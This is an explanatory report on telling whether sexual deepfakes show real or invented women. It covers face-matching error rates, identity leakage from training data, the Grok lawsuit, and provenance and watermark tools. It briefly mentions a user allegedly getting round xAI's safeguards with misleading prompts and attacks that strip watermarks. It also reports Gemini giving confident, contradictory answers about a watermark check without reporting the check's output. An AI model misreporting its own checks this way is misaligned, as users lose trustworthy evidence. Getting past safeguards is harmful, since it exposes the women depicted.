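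Grother also reports results with each algorithm's threshold set so that about 0.2% of searches for East European women produced a false match. At that setting, one algorithm wrongly matched 1 in 16 East Asian women. If invented faces produced false matches at the same rates as these photographs, searching NIST's gallery for 900 of them with that algorithm would give about two false matches if the faces looked East European and about 56 if they looked East Asian. Investigators in cases like the South Korean ones, who might want to search for the face of a young East Asian woman, would need an algorithm that performs well on such faces. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms produce few false matches on Chinese faces.

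### Twins and lookalikes

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested NIST's one-to-one algorithms on 698 pairs of twins. They set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 comparisons between unrelated people of the same sex produced a false match. Five of the most accurate algorithms still wrongly matched identical twins more than 99% of the time and same-sex fraternal twins 78% to 85% of the time. Algorithms that had improved on ordinary photographs were no better at telling twins apart, and a threshold high enough to separate twins would have rejected too many pairs of photographs of the same person to be useful.

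*Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a later study, found that a neural network was better than people at identifying twins from different angles. This is compatible with the earlier result, because software may usually score two pictures of the same twin slightly higher than one picture of each twin, yet score both pairs above the threshold for a match. Someone comparing a deepfake with photographs of both twins could use that difference, but a search of a gallery containing only one of them would report a match either way.

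Unrelated lookalikes are harder to rule out than identical twins, who are rare and usually known to the woman. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) tested a leading face-recognition system on pairs of lookalikes and found very high similarity scores and a significant rise in false matches. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) used the average score of identical twins as a threshold and found unrelated pairs who scored above it, but did not measure how common such pairs are.

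Choosing people for their resemblance to an image affects one-to-one comparisons as well as searches. Suppose a woman comes forward because a colleague told her that a sexual image looks like her. The software matches the image to her photograph, and an expert testifies that this happens by chance only once in a million comparisons. That figure applies to pairs of people who weren't chosen for their resemblance. But the colleague noticed the image because it looked like her, so the relevant figure is how often the software matches different people who already look alike to others, which is much higher. The match adds some evidence, but it mostly confirms the resemblance the colleague had already noticed.

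Rathgeb and colleagues also built a detector for lookalikes, which uses the differences between two face embeddings instead of one overall score. It can be set to mistake lookalikes for the same person about 2.7% of the time and to reject genuine pairs of pictures at the same rate. That is useful at a passport gate, where the traveller either is or isn't the passport holder. It is less clear what the detector should report about a generated picture made to resemble a woman, because there is no second person to detect.

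### When the search finds nobody

Face matching cannot distinguish a real woman who is not in the gallery from an invented one, because both should produce no match. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images show real people, but only 100 of those people are in the gallery. A strict search finds 95 of them and makes no false matches. Of the 905 images without a match, 405 still show a real person. The lack of a match therefore lowers the chance that an image shows a real person only from 50% to about 45%.

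A face search may miss a person even when her photograph is in the gallery. The maker may have changed her face enough to lower the match score but not enough to stop her friends recognising her, or the generator may have produced a poor likeness. Old photographs also make a miss more likely, especially when they date from school. According to Grother, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whom border officials had photographed as young teenagers and again ten years later. She may also be identifiable by a tattoo or a caption rather than her face. If the image joins a real woman's body to an invented face, which the judges in Goyang could not rule out, a face search cannot find her however good the gallery is.

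Blended faces cause the opposite problem. Grother describes morphs, single images made from two people's faces to resemble both. A fraudster can use one as a passport photograph so that two people can travel on the same passport. A sexual image with a blended face could match two women in a gallery, and neither match would be a mistake in the ordinary sense, because the maker used both their faces. It would still be a legal question whether the image depicts either woman.

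### Whether thresholds carry over to generated faces

The NIST error rates come from photographs of real people and may not hold for generated faces. If a generator tends to produce ordinary-looking faces, those faces would cause more false matches than the faces of a random sample of people. Misses would also be more common if a generator copies a particular woman imperfectly.

Grother warns that face-matching software can behave strangely with pictures unlike those it was designed for. Some low-resolution images of different people receive high similarity scores, and false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera. A difficult image may therefore produce a false match rather than no match.

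The operator could test a threshold by generating several thousand faces without requesting a particular person, searching the gallery for them and counting the hits. These hits measure coincidence only if the gallery contains nobody whose pictures trained the generator, since some generated faces closely resemble people in the training data. The operator would also need to search for deliberate likenesses of enrolled people to see how many are missed, and to repeat the test for each generator and whenever the matching software changed.

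Even with a well-tested threshold, face-matching software measures likeness by its own calculation, while most of the laws on sexual deepfakes depend on what people would recognise. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the judgments of 177 people with those of 10 face-recognition networks. People and networks tended to agree about which pictures of the same person looked most alike, but they disagreed strikingly about which different people looked most alike. Accidental resemblance is between different people, so the software is least like a human viewer in the cases where a court would most want its help. It might link an invented face to a woman whose colleagues see no resemblance, or miss a likeness that is obvious to everyone who knows her.

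Grother thinks that software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, but that people may do better with faces they know well. The New South Wales test depends on what someone who knew the real person would think, so an acquaintance's opinion is better evidence than a face-matching score. Face matching is more useful for finding a candidate, whom investigators can then connect to the image through a source photograph, a prompt or a message.

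### Limits on searching strangers' faces

A false hit could lead police to tell an unrelated woman that a sexual image of her is circulating, or make other people believe that she posed for it. Police arrested two innocent men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after face searches returned the wrong person. A correct hit can also do harm if it gives a woman's name to someone who had only a picture of her.

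The law restricts who may run face-matching searches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may process biometric data to identify someone only on limited grounds, such as that person's explicit consent. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or from security cameras. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't.

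The United States has no comparable federal statute, but the FTC can act against unfair business practices. In 2023 it announced a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition, after the pharmacy chain's system had generated thousands of false matches. The FTC could take similar action against an image platform that searched the faces of everyone in its users' pictures, even if the platform meant to protect the people in them.

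AI companies also restrict face identification. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to read images in 2023, it trained the model to refuse requests to identify people from their faces. Anthropic's guidance for developers has also said that Claude will not name people in images. These rules protect people from stalkers, but they also mean that a general-purpose assistant normally cannot check whether a face belongs to a real person by searching for a match. Relaxing them for sexual images would be a mistake, because a user who asks whether a picture shows a real woman may be trying to find her.

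### Matching only people who have enrolled

A platform can avoid much of this by searching only for people who have asked it to. In October 2025 YouTube began offering creators in its partner programme a tool called likeness detection. A creator enrols with an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for that face in other people's uploads and shows possible matches to the creator, who can ask for a video's removal. The software finds resemblances, and YouTube warned that these might include genuine footage. The creator, who knows what they have filmed, judges whether a video is fake.

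A small gallery also produces far fewer false matches. If 10,000 people enrol and the chance of a false match is 1 in a million per comparison, an invented face has about a 1% chance of matching somebody, compared with 63% in the gallery of a million. The 900 invented faces would then produce about nine false hits instead of 569. This advantage would disappear if everyone enrolled.

Enrolment protects only people who know about it and are willing to provide a face scan. Most of the women in the Halifax and South Korean cases were not public figures, and a schoolmate or colleague has little reason to enrol before anything has happened. A platform could let a victim enrol after she finds the first image, which would help it detect later ones.

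The platform still has to compute an embedding for every face it checks, including those of people who never consented. Deleting the embeddings immediately reduces the privacy risk, but a law that requires consent before collection may not exempt a brief scan. The platform also needs an appeal process for lookalikes, such as the performer who resembles a celebrity. She could prove her identity, but a man with a generated image of an invented woman could not offer similar proof, because the woman does not exist.

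## Invented faces that resemble people in the training data

When a user asks an image generator for an invented woman, it may instead reproduce the face of someone in its training photographs, a problem called identity leakage. The user may not know this has happened, because he may never have seen the real person.

### How a training face can come back

Many current generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a photograph, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. If the training data contains many copies of the same photograph, the model can learn it in detail. Given a prompt that resembles the photograph's caption, the model may then produce almost the same picture from new noise.

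A generator can also learn a person's face without copying any one photograph, and reproduce it in a new pose or lighting. Researchers compare pixels to find copied photographs, and compare face embeddings to find reproduced faces. Both methods normally require access to the training photographs.

### Copied photographs

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested whether an early version of Stable Diffusion, trained on 160 million images, would generate copies of them. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated images, because models memorise duplicates far more often, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in total. Each picture started from new random noise and should have looked different, so they suspected memorisation when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical.

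They then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images. They recovered 94 training images with a strict numerical test, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the recovered images.

That is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried, and they had chosen the images most likely to be reproduced. Google's Imagen copied more often, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, while the same test on 10,000 unusual images found no copies in Stable Diffusion. A model can therefore copy a photograph that appears only once in its training data, but duplication makes copying much more likely.

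The prompts in this experiment were captions from the training data, and some of them named people. One of the copies was a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, a public figure, but the prompt was her name, and a user who types that is asking for her. Other researchers recovered shop photographs with ordinary phrases about clothing, which is better evidence that a real person can appear unrequested.

The test also counted only copies of training photographs. When Nasr and colleagues asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got an easily recognisable picture of him, but it did not count because it did not match any training photograph.

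Users can create a further risk by fine-tuning a generator, or training it a little more on a small set of pictures, often of one subject. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that some defences against memorisation depend on careful selection of the training data, which is impractical with so few pictures. People share fine-tuned generators online, and somebody who downloads one may not know whose face it was trained on.

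### Copied people

*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) looked for people from the training data in faces made by an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones.

The researchers trained GANs on photographs of people whose identities they knew. They also trained a face classifier on different photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone the GANs had trained on. They then generated about 17,000 faces and had the classifier match each one to the person it most resembled. The classifier had to pick somebody for every face, so a single match was weak evidence. But if it picked the same person more than 20 times, the researchers guessed that this person was in the GAN's training data.

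The table shows how well this worked for StyleGAN, a leading face generator of the time.

| People in the training data | Photographs | Guesses that were right | Right by chance | Training people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 20,000 | 40.5% | 0.7% | 51.7% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 1.3% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 75.5% | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

With 880 people, the guesses were only slightly better than chance. But adding people did not protect those who had far more photographs than everyone else. In another test, the researchers combined 2,000 people who had about 20 photographs each with 80 who had about 300 each. When they looked for the 80, their guesses were right 56% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance, although they found fewer than a quarter of the group.

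In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel examined six collections of generated faces that other researchers had made to train face-recognition software, partly to avoid using real people's photographs. For each collection, they compared every generated face with every face in the generator's training data, ranked the pairs by similarity, and inspected the top 1,500 by eye.

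All six collections of generated faces contained people from the training data. Some pictures were slightly changed versions of a training photograph, and others seemed to show the same person in a different pose or light. DCFace, one of the six, contained such faces even though its makers had tried to remove any that were too similar to the training photographs.

Several observers agreed on each published example. The study excluded children because both software and people have difficulty telling whether two pictures show the same child. This caution makes the examples more convincing, but the study does not measure how common leakage is.

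Similarity scores alone were not enough to show that DCFace's generator had copied real people. Nearly every generated face matched somebody in the training data at a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. But the generator had trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs from the web. Comparing any face with that many photographs at that threshold should produce about 49 false matches, so a match is expected even if the generator copied nobody. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel recognised this, so they also checked by eye.

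Checking by eye also has problems when the observer doesn't know the people. Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, showed 66 people pairs of faces and asked whether both were the same person. The viewers answered "same" for 50.7% of pairs in which a GAN had made one face partly from the other, 50.3% of pairs that showed one real person, and 52.2% of pairs that showed two different people. They were guessing, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a friend would recognise the person behind a generated face.

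### When resemblance is not leakage

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed that similarity scores can be badly misleading. They used five face-recognition programs to compare nine collections of generated faces with four collections of real photographs. When they averaged the programs' scores and set a threshold of one false match per 1,000 comparisons, all nine generated collections seemed to leak completely from CASIA-WebFace, though five had no connection with it. The researchers call this "phantom leakage".

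The match rate also depended heavily on the program used. For one pair of collections, one program matched 0.3% of the generated faces to a real person and another matched 97.4%.

The researchers therefore proposed a baseline, which is how closely unrelated real people resemble one another. For each real face, they find the most similar face belonging to somebody else. For each generated face, they find the most similar real face. They then combine the two sets of scores into a measure called Scaled Overlap:

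SO = 100 × ∫ f(x) F(x) dx

Here f(x) describes how often a generated face's best score is x, and F(x) is the share of real faces whose best score with another person is below x. The result is the percentage chance that a random generated face is closer to its nearest real person than a random real face is to its nearest other person. A result of 50 means that generated faces resemble real people about as much as real people resemble one another. The researchers treat a higher result as evidence of leakage.

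They calculated this for single pictures and for the average embedding of all the pictures meant to show one person. On the second measure, three collections scored above 50 against real faces their makers had used: IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3).

CemiFace included five actual photographs among its 55 images of each supposedly invented person. Without them, its score was still about 89. Most of its leakage came from conditioning, the extra input that specifies which identity a generator should produce. CemiFace used real people's faces as that input, so real identities can leak through conditioning as well as through training data.

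The researchers also tested whether each generated face resembled one person or many. They took the ten real photographs most similar to each face and counted the people in them. If a generator had reproduced one person, that person's photographs should fill most of the ten places. The ten photographs usually showed six to eight people. In most collections, a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of the generated faces. The highest figures were 6.6% for SFace2 and 5.6% for IDNet, both compared with CASIA-WebFace.

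Most of these faces therefore do not seem to be disguised portraits of one person. But 6.6% of SFace2's roughly 1.05 million images is about 69,000. Some of those may look like one real person only by coincidence, and nobody can rule that out without looking at the individual pictures.

An average can also hide a small number of copies. Suppose a collection of a million pictures scores 20, and somebody replaces 1% of them with exact copies of the real photographs, which score 100. The new score is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8, which still looks safe, although 10,000 of the pictures now show real people. This helps explain why Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could find leaked faces in DCFace even though it scores below 50. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that their measure is for whole collections, and that finding a particular leaked face still takes direct comparison and a human check.

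### Commercial image generators

These face studies do not give a leakage rate for commercial image generators. The researchers knew which photographs were in each collection. Companies often do not disclose their training data, so an outsider would first have to find out whether it included a particular set of photographs. Most of the generators in the studies also made only faces, whereas commercial generators make all kinds of pictures in response to prompts.

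The experiments suggest that people whose pictures are repeated often in the training data are most at risk. A celebrity or a model in a widely copied advertisement may appear there hundreds of times. A woman with a few pictures on social media is much less likely to reappear in generated images, unless somebody fine-tunes a generator on them.

A company could check a disputed image against its own training data. An investigator without the data could use the method of Nasr and colleagues and run the suspect's prompt several hundred times. If many of the results were nearly identical, the generator had probably memorised a photograph, though the investigator would still have to find it. Varied results would not rule out that the face came from the training data, because a generator can show a learned face in many different pictures.

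### Training, resemblance and depiction

People arguing about invented faces often confuse three claims: that a generator trained on a woman's photograph, that its output resembles her, and that its output depicts her. None of these claims proves either of the others.

The claim about training is true of a huge number of people. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers built most of the well-known face collections by copying pictures from the web without consent. One of them, WebFace260M, covers 4 million people. The makers have withdrawn many of these collections, but copies still circulate. Using someone's photograph this way may wrong her whatever the generator later produces. Evidence that it was used has to come from the training data or the developer's records.

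Phantom leakage shows that a generated face can closely resemble a woman whose photographs were not in the training data. A woman who wants to connect such a resemblance to training would need to show that it is much closer than is normal between strangers, or that the image repeats details of a particular photograph, such as its background.

Whether a generated picture depicts a woman whose photograph was in the training data is a legal question, and a near copy of that photograph would be strong evidence that it does. The Tokyo judges could have compared such a picture with the photograph, as they did with the traced images. But the man who typed the prompt did not choose the photograph and may never have seen it. If the law requires him to know that the image shows a real person, he is in much the same position as a man who generates a face that resembles a stranger by accident.

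A generated face that draws slightly on images of thousands of women probably depicts none of them, even though all of their images were used in training. Jankowicz (2026) criticizes the *Anderegg* ruling, which protected private possession of images of invented children, arguing in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* that AI-generated abuse images necessarily use actual children. Jankowicz cites Stanford researchers who found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, the generator in that case.

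This is a strong argument for controlling what developers train on. It does not show that Anderegg's pictures depicted any of those children, and the government conceded that it could not link the pictures to any of them. "Necessarily" is also too strong, because a generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures.

### The lawsuit over Grok's training

A woman suing as Jane Doe 1 makes all three claims against xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in a proposed class action filed in federal court in San Jose, California, on 26 August 2026. According to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), she is a victim of childhood sexual abuse, and images of the abuse have circulated online for nearly two decades. She alleges that Grok drew on them to produce new images of her. She seeks damages under Masha's Law, which allows victims of federal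 child pornography offences to recover at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds.

These are allegations, and the evidence behind them differs. The complaint says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated material on xAI depicting her. If the Centre is right, its finding supports the claims that the output resembles and depicts her.

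The training claim relies more on inference. According to the complaint, as quoted by Jankowicz, Grok's terms treat public posts on the social network X and Grok's own outputs as training data by default. Doe's lawyers argue that abuse images posted on X would therefore have entered the training data. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) adds that the complaint describes a possible cycle in which xAI trains Grok on images that Grok made. But the terms do not prove that xAI used a particular file, since it may have filtered the data first.

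Even if Doe proved that Grok had produced a new image of her, that would not prove that it had trained on pictures of her. A user could have uploaded an old picture and asked Grok to alter it, and the complaint also accuses xAI of designing Grok to alter photographs of real people.

The difference could matter legally because Doe is now an adult. The federal definition of an "identifiable minor" can still cover her if somebody used a childhood picture of her to make the new image. Altering an uploaded picture clearly fits that definition, but a court would have to decide whether training a generator on the picture does too.

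But if xAI did train on these images, their long circulation would make memorisation more likely. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that, according to the complaint, law enforcement has submitted hundreds of thousands of files from her case to NCMEC.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the lawsuit, and xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request. Elon Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and implied that users were mainly responsible for what it produced. xAI also placed responsibility on a user in July, when it sued one for allegedly getting round its safeguards with misleading prompts (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). In these statements, neither Musk nor xAI addressed whether Doe's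 images were in the training data.

According to the complaint, her images have well-known hash values, digital fingerprints that software uses to recognise known files. CyberScoop reports that the complaint also alleges these values have appeared in Grok's deepfakes. A hash match would be good evidence that a known image, or something very close to it, was on the platform, but a newly generated picture would not normally share the old file's hash. The hashes would be more useful for testing the training claim, because if xAI kept its training files, investigators could check them for matches without anyone having to judge a resemblance.

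## Uploaded photos of unknown origin and provenance tools

Courts usually examine a sexual image after someone has made it, but an image platform may have to consider whether the person is real before generating the image. Suppose a user uploads a portrait of a woman to an AI image editor, says it is AI-generated, and asks for a sexual version. The face may be invented, but the portrait could also be a photograph of his colleague, an AI-generated likeness of her, or a photograph of her retouched with AI. If he found it on social media, he may not know which.

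The platform can check the file in several ways, most of which test the user's claim that the portrait is AI-generated. These checks are much less useful for showing whether the woman is invented, which is what he wants the model to conclude.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about its origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls each record a manifest. To create one, a camera, editing program or image generator lists statements about the picture, such as which device captured it or what edits it has had. The device or program then combines these statements into a claim, which it signs.

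Signing uses a pair of matching keys. The company behind the tool keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a certificate. The tool calculates a hash of the picture, a number that changes with any change to the picture, and uses the private key to sign the hash together with the statements. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the picture or the statements have changed since signing.

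A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The statements in the record could still be false, so a verifier has to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and of trusted services that certify the time of signing.

If the uploaded portrait has a valid provenance record from an image generator, the user is right that AI produced the file. If the record comes from a phone camera, the user is probably wrong, although somebody could have photographed a generated face on a screen.

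OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, describes one such check, which reports whether the record is trusted, valid, invalid or not present. The main result is "detected" only if a trusted or valid record lists OpenAI as the issuer and marks the content as AI-generated. The result for a portrait with a camera maker's record would therefore be "not detected", though the response may still include the issuer's name. A platform that read only the main result would miss the best evidence against the user's claim.

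A missing provenance record means very little. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading or downloading a file can remove its record, and resizing it, changing its format or taking a screenshot can break the record. Many cameras and generators never add one. The checker may therefore return the same result for a snapshot of the colleague and a generated face that has been through a messaging app. An invalid record shows a problem in the file's history, but an innocent edit can cause it.

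C2PA would be most useful if a file's whole history survived. C2PA's guidance for developers recommends recording each significant event, such as when a picture is created or exported from an editing program. If a camera and an AI editor both did this, the platform could learn that the "AI-generated" portrait started as a photograph. But every program the file passed through would have to support C2PA, and a user who wants to hide the photograph can delete the record.

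### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when a record does not. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to watermark all the images its AI generates. After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network makes small changes to it that people do not notice. A second network checks pictures for those changes to decide whether the watermark is present. The watermark can also carry a short code.

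The researchers tested a version available to partner companies by applying 30 common kinds of edit to 10,000 images. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when set to raise a false alarm on about one unmarked image in 1,000. It still found 99.72% when they made every edit as severe as their test allowed.

Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-made faces, cites an attack that removes such watermarks without spoiling the picture and a finding that basic edits can weaken SynthID. But the user with the portrait has no reason to remove a watermark, since it would support his story. A more important weakness here is that a photograph of a real woman can carry a genuine watermark. Google announced in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that it would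 watermark photographs edited with one of its AI tools, but said that some edits may be too small to mark.

The detector finds only watermarks from participating companies. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026. In October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a separate site for checking content from Google and its partners, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Apple's models would follow "soon". A portrait from any other generator has no SynthID watermark. The Australian research centre ADM+S explains that the tool cannot distinguish AI-generated content in general from other content.

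How the platform queries a provenance tool also matters. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check the picture for SynthID. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered it. Asked again, it called the picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it answered that a SynthID check had found no sign of Google's AI. The reporters could not tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss.

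The second answer is the most worrying for a platform, because a chatbot can give a confident opinion about a picture without reporting any watermark check. A model deciding about an upload should receive the detector's own output.

### Detectors and human judges

AI-image detectors look for traces that generators tend to leave, often in the image's fine detail. They work without cooperation from the company that made the generator, but they make many more mistakes than a watermark check.

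*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors and tested them on 2,000 images. The combination got 106 wrong, labelling 66 real images as generated and 40 generated images as real. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed, with a median of about 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the others. Three of the five detectors relied on fine detail, which compression removes.

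Other tests found the same weakness. In *DailyBench* (2026), the FPD detector was right about 74% to 85% of the time on three of the harder generators after heavy compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured how often a detector scores a random generated picture higher than a random real one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. One detector fell from 83.5% to 77.5% as compression increased. Another seemed to improve, partly because the real and generated test pictures came in different file formats. Saving all the pictures in the same way removed about half of the apparent improvement.

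These tests mostly used pictures of all kinds, so the error rates for portraits may differ. Results on ordinary uploads are probably worse. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) reports that many standard tests use files straight from the generator, which have not been compressed, screenshotted or rephotographed. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that a widely used test overstates how well detectors work on pictures in circulation.

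A user who copies his colleague's picture from social media will usually have a compressed file, the kind detectors handle worst. If the detector wrongly labels her photograph as generated, it supports his false claim that the picture doesn't show a real person. The opposite mistake, labelling an invented face as a photograph, only leads the platform to doubt an honest user.

A human moderator would not do much better. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary viewers with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants saw 80 real faces and 80 generated by StyleGAN3, an image generator trained on pictures of faces.

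| Viewers | Generated faces they identified | With about five minutes' training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 30–31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

These percentages are low partly because untrained viewers tended to answer "real". After the researchers corrected for this, untrained super-recognisers performed at chance, and untrained ordinary people performed below chance because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones. Training brought ordinary people up to chance and super-recognisers above it.

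The training taught viewers to look for mistakes such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, so it will help less as generators stop making them. Knowing the person may not help either, as the experiment with ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities found.

### Finding an earlier copy

A reverse image search finds other copies of a picture, whereas the gallery search described earlier finds the same face in different pictures. If the uploaded portrait turns up on a company's staff page, the user's story looks doubtful. A copy posted in 2012 would be especially persuasive, because image generators could not produce a realistic portrait then. The Tokyo judges trusted old photo books for a similar reason.

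A recent copy is weaker evidence that the woman exists. Gray and colleagues note that people have used generated faces to make fake social media accounts look genuine, so a profile with a name and a portrait does not prove that she is real. The search may also lead to a website that displays invented faces, which would support the user's account.

Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests that a search can help show whether a picture is new and not the work of AI. But a search that finds no copies cannot show this, because that would be the result for both a private photograph from a colleague's phone and a face generated this morning. The page also recommends checking the original file for the camera model and date. These details help if the user is careless, but they are usually unsigned, and anyone can edit them.

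Hash matching compares a picture's hash with a list of hashes of known images. Many matching systems use perceptual hashes, which, unlike the hash in a C2PA record, stay similar after small changes to the picture. *Separating fact from fiction*, from the British charity the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), says perceptual hashes can find near-duplicates even after somebody has cropped or resized them. However, a crop or a filter can still prevent a match. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the method needs a database of previously identified images.

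StopNCII, a free service that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, runs a database of hashes of intimate images of adults, including deepfakes. A woman selects the picture on her own device, and the software sends only the picture's hash to participating platforms. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* notes that this works only for known images, so she needs a copy of the picture.

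NCMEC (2026) offers the same help to people whose sexual images date from before they turned 18, through a service called Take It Down (separate from the Act of that name). The service also depends on participating companies, and NCMEC says it does not work on encrypted platforms.

Neither service would help with the uploaded portrait. They accept only sexual or partly nude images, so an ordinary picture of a woman's face would not be in their databases, even if she had already reported deepfakes made from it. A sexual version produced by the model would be a new image, so it would not match anything in the databases either. The woman could add its hash once she found a copy, and participating platforms could then block further uploads.

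Unlike the other checks, a StopNCII match provides some evidence about the person. The service accepts images only from the person they show, so a match means that somebody has claimed to be that person. But submitters do not have to give their names, and nobody looks at the picture when they submit the hash. Like a removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a match depends on the submitter's own statement.

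### A generated portrait of a real woman

Even a perfect test of whether AI made the portrait would not establish whether the woman exists. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that in July 2026 the watermark exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The detector correctly showed that AI had made the picture, but it still depicted a real person, whom viewers recognised only because he is famous. If a generator had made a similar picture of the user's colleague, the detector would have given the same result, and the moderator would not have recognised her.

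As a hypothetical example, suppose that users upload 1,000 portraits that they describe as AI-generated. Half are really photographs of real women, and half are generated, including 150 likenesses of real women. A detector that recognizes every generated portrait but mistakes a tenth of the photographs for generated ones would confirm 550 portraits as generated, of which 200, or 36%, show a real woman. A perfect detector would confirm only the 500 generated portraits, but 150 of those, or 30%, would still show a real woman, so a better detector can solve only part of the problem.

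An AI edit can mislead a platform in a similar way. If someone uses AI to replace the background of the colleague's photo, the file may gain a watermark and a signed record from a well-known company. Both would be genuine, but her face might be unchanged.

The company whose generator made the portrait may have better evidence, if it kept the original request. An outside platform cannot recover that request from a watermark, and OpenAI tells developers not to infer a prompt or a creator from its provenance tool's results.

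### Invented faces on real women's bodies

The user might have taken the portrait from an "AI influencer", a social media account that presents a generated woman as its owner. 404 Media's April 2024 investigation *'AI Instagram Influencers' Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* found that people running such accounts were downloading videos of real models and sex workers, replacing their faces with an invented one, and using the videos to advertise paid subscriptions.

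One account with 94,000 followers posted its version of a video two days after an Australian model published the original. Another, with 258,000 followers, sold subscriptions to pictures that put its invented face on a well-known adult performer's body. Each account used the same face in all its stolen videos, but the bodies often belonged to different women. Not all of these women were well known. One YouTube tutorial used videos from a stranger with just over 2,000 followers.

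The practice grew quickly. For *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, a later investigation by 404 Media and WIRED, reporters reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts, many of which used stolen videos. Black Enterprise, summarising a Glamour investigation, describes a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone who found that an AI influencer was copying her videos, including a dance she had posted nearly four years earlier.

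If the user uploads a full-length picture from one of these accounts, he can truthfully say that AI generated the face. A watermark or a detector might confirm it, and a search for the face would lead back to the influencer. But a sexual version of the picture might use a real woman's body, and countries differ on whether she would legally count as the person depicted. 404 Media found it very hard to recognise the videos as fakes without the originals beside them. A reverse image search for a frame of the video might find the original if it matched the clothes and room rather than the new face.

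Even the face may come from a real person. Another YouTube video that 404 Media found explained how to make an AI influencer "based on a real person", an athlete with about 3 million followers. The publication Indicator found half a dozen AI influencers, with roughly 1 million followers between them, whose accounts had posted fake photographs of the invented woman beside a real celebrity. Asking whether such a picture is AI-generated would produce one answer, yes, for the whole file, even though one of the two people in it is real.

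The table shows how much each check could add to the user's own statement about the portrait.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record (C2PA) | Who signed the file's history, and that nobody has changed it since | Nearly everything, since many tools add no record and sharing often removes it |
| Invisible watermark (SynthID) | A participating company's AI very probably made or edited the picture | It may be a photograph, come from another company's generator or have lost its watermark |
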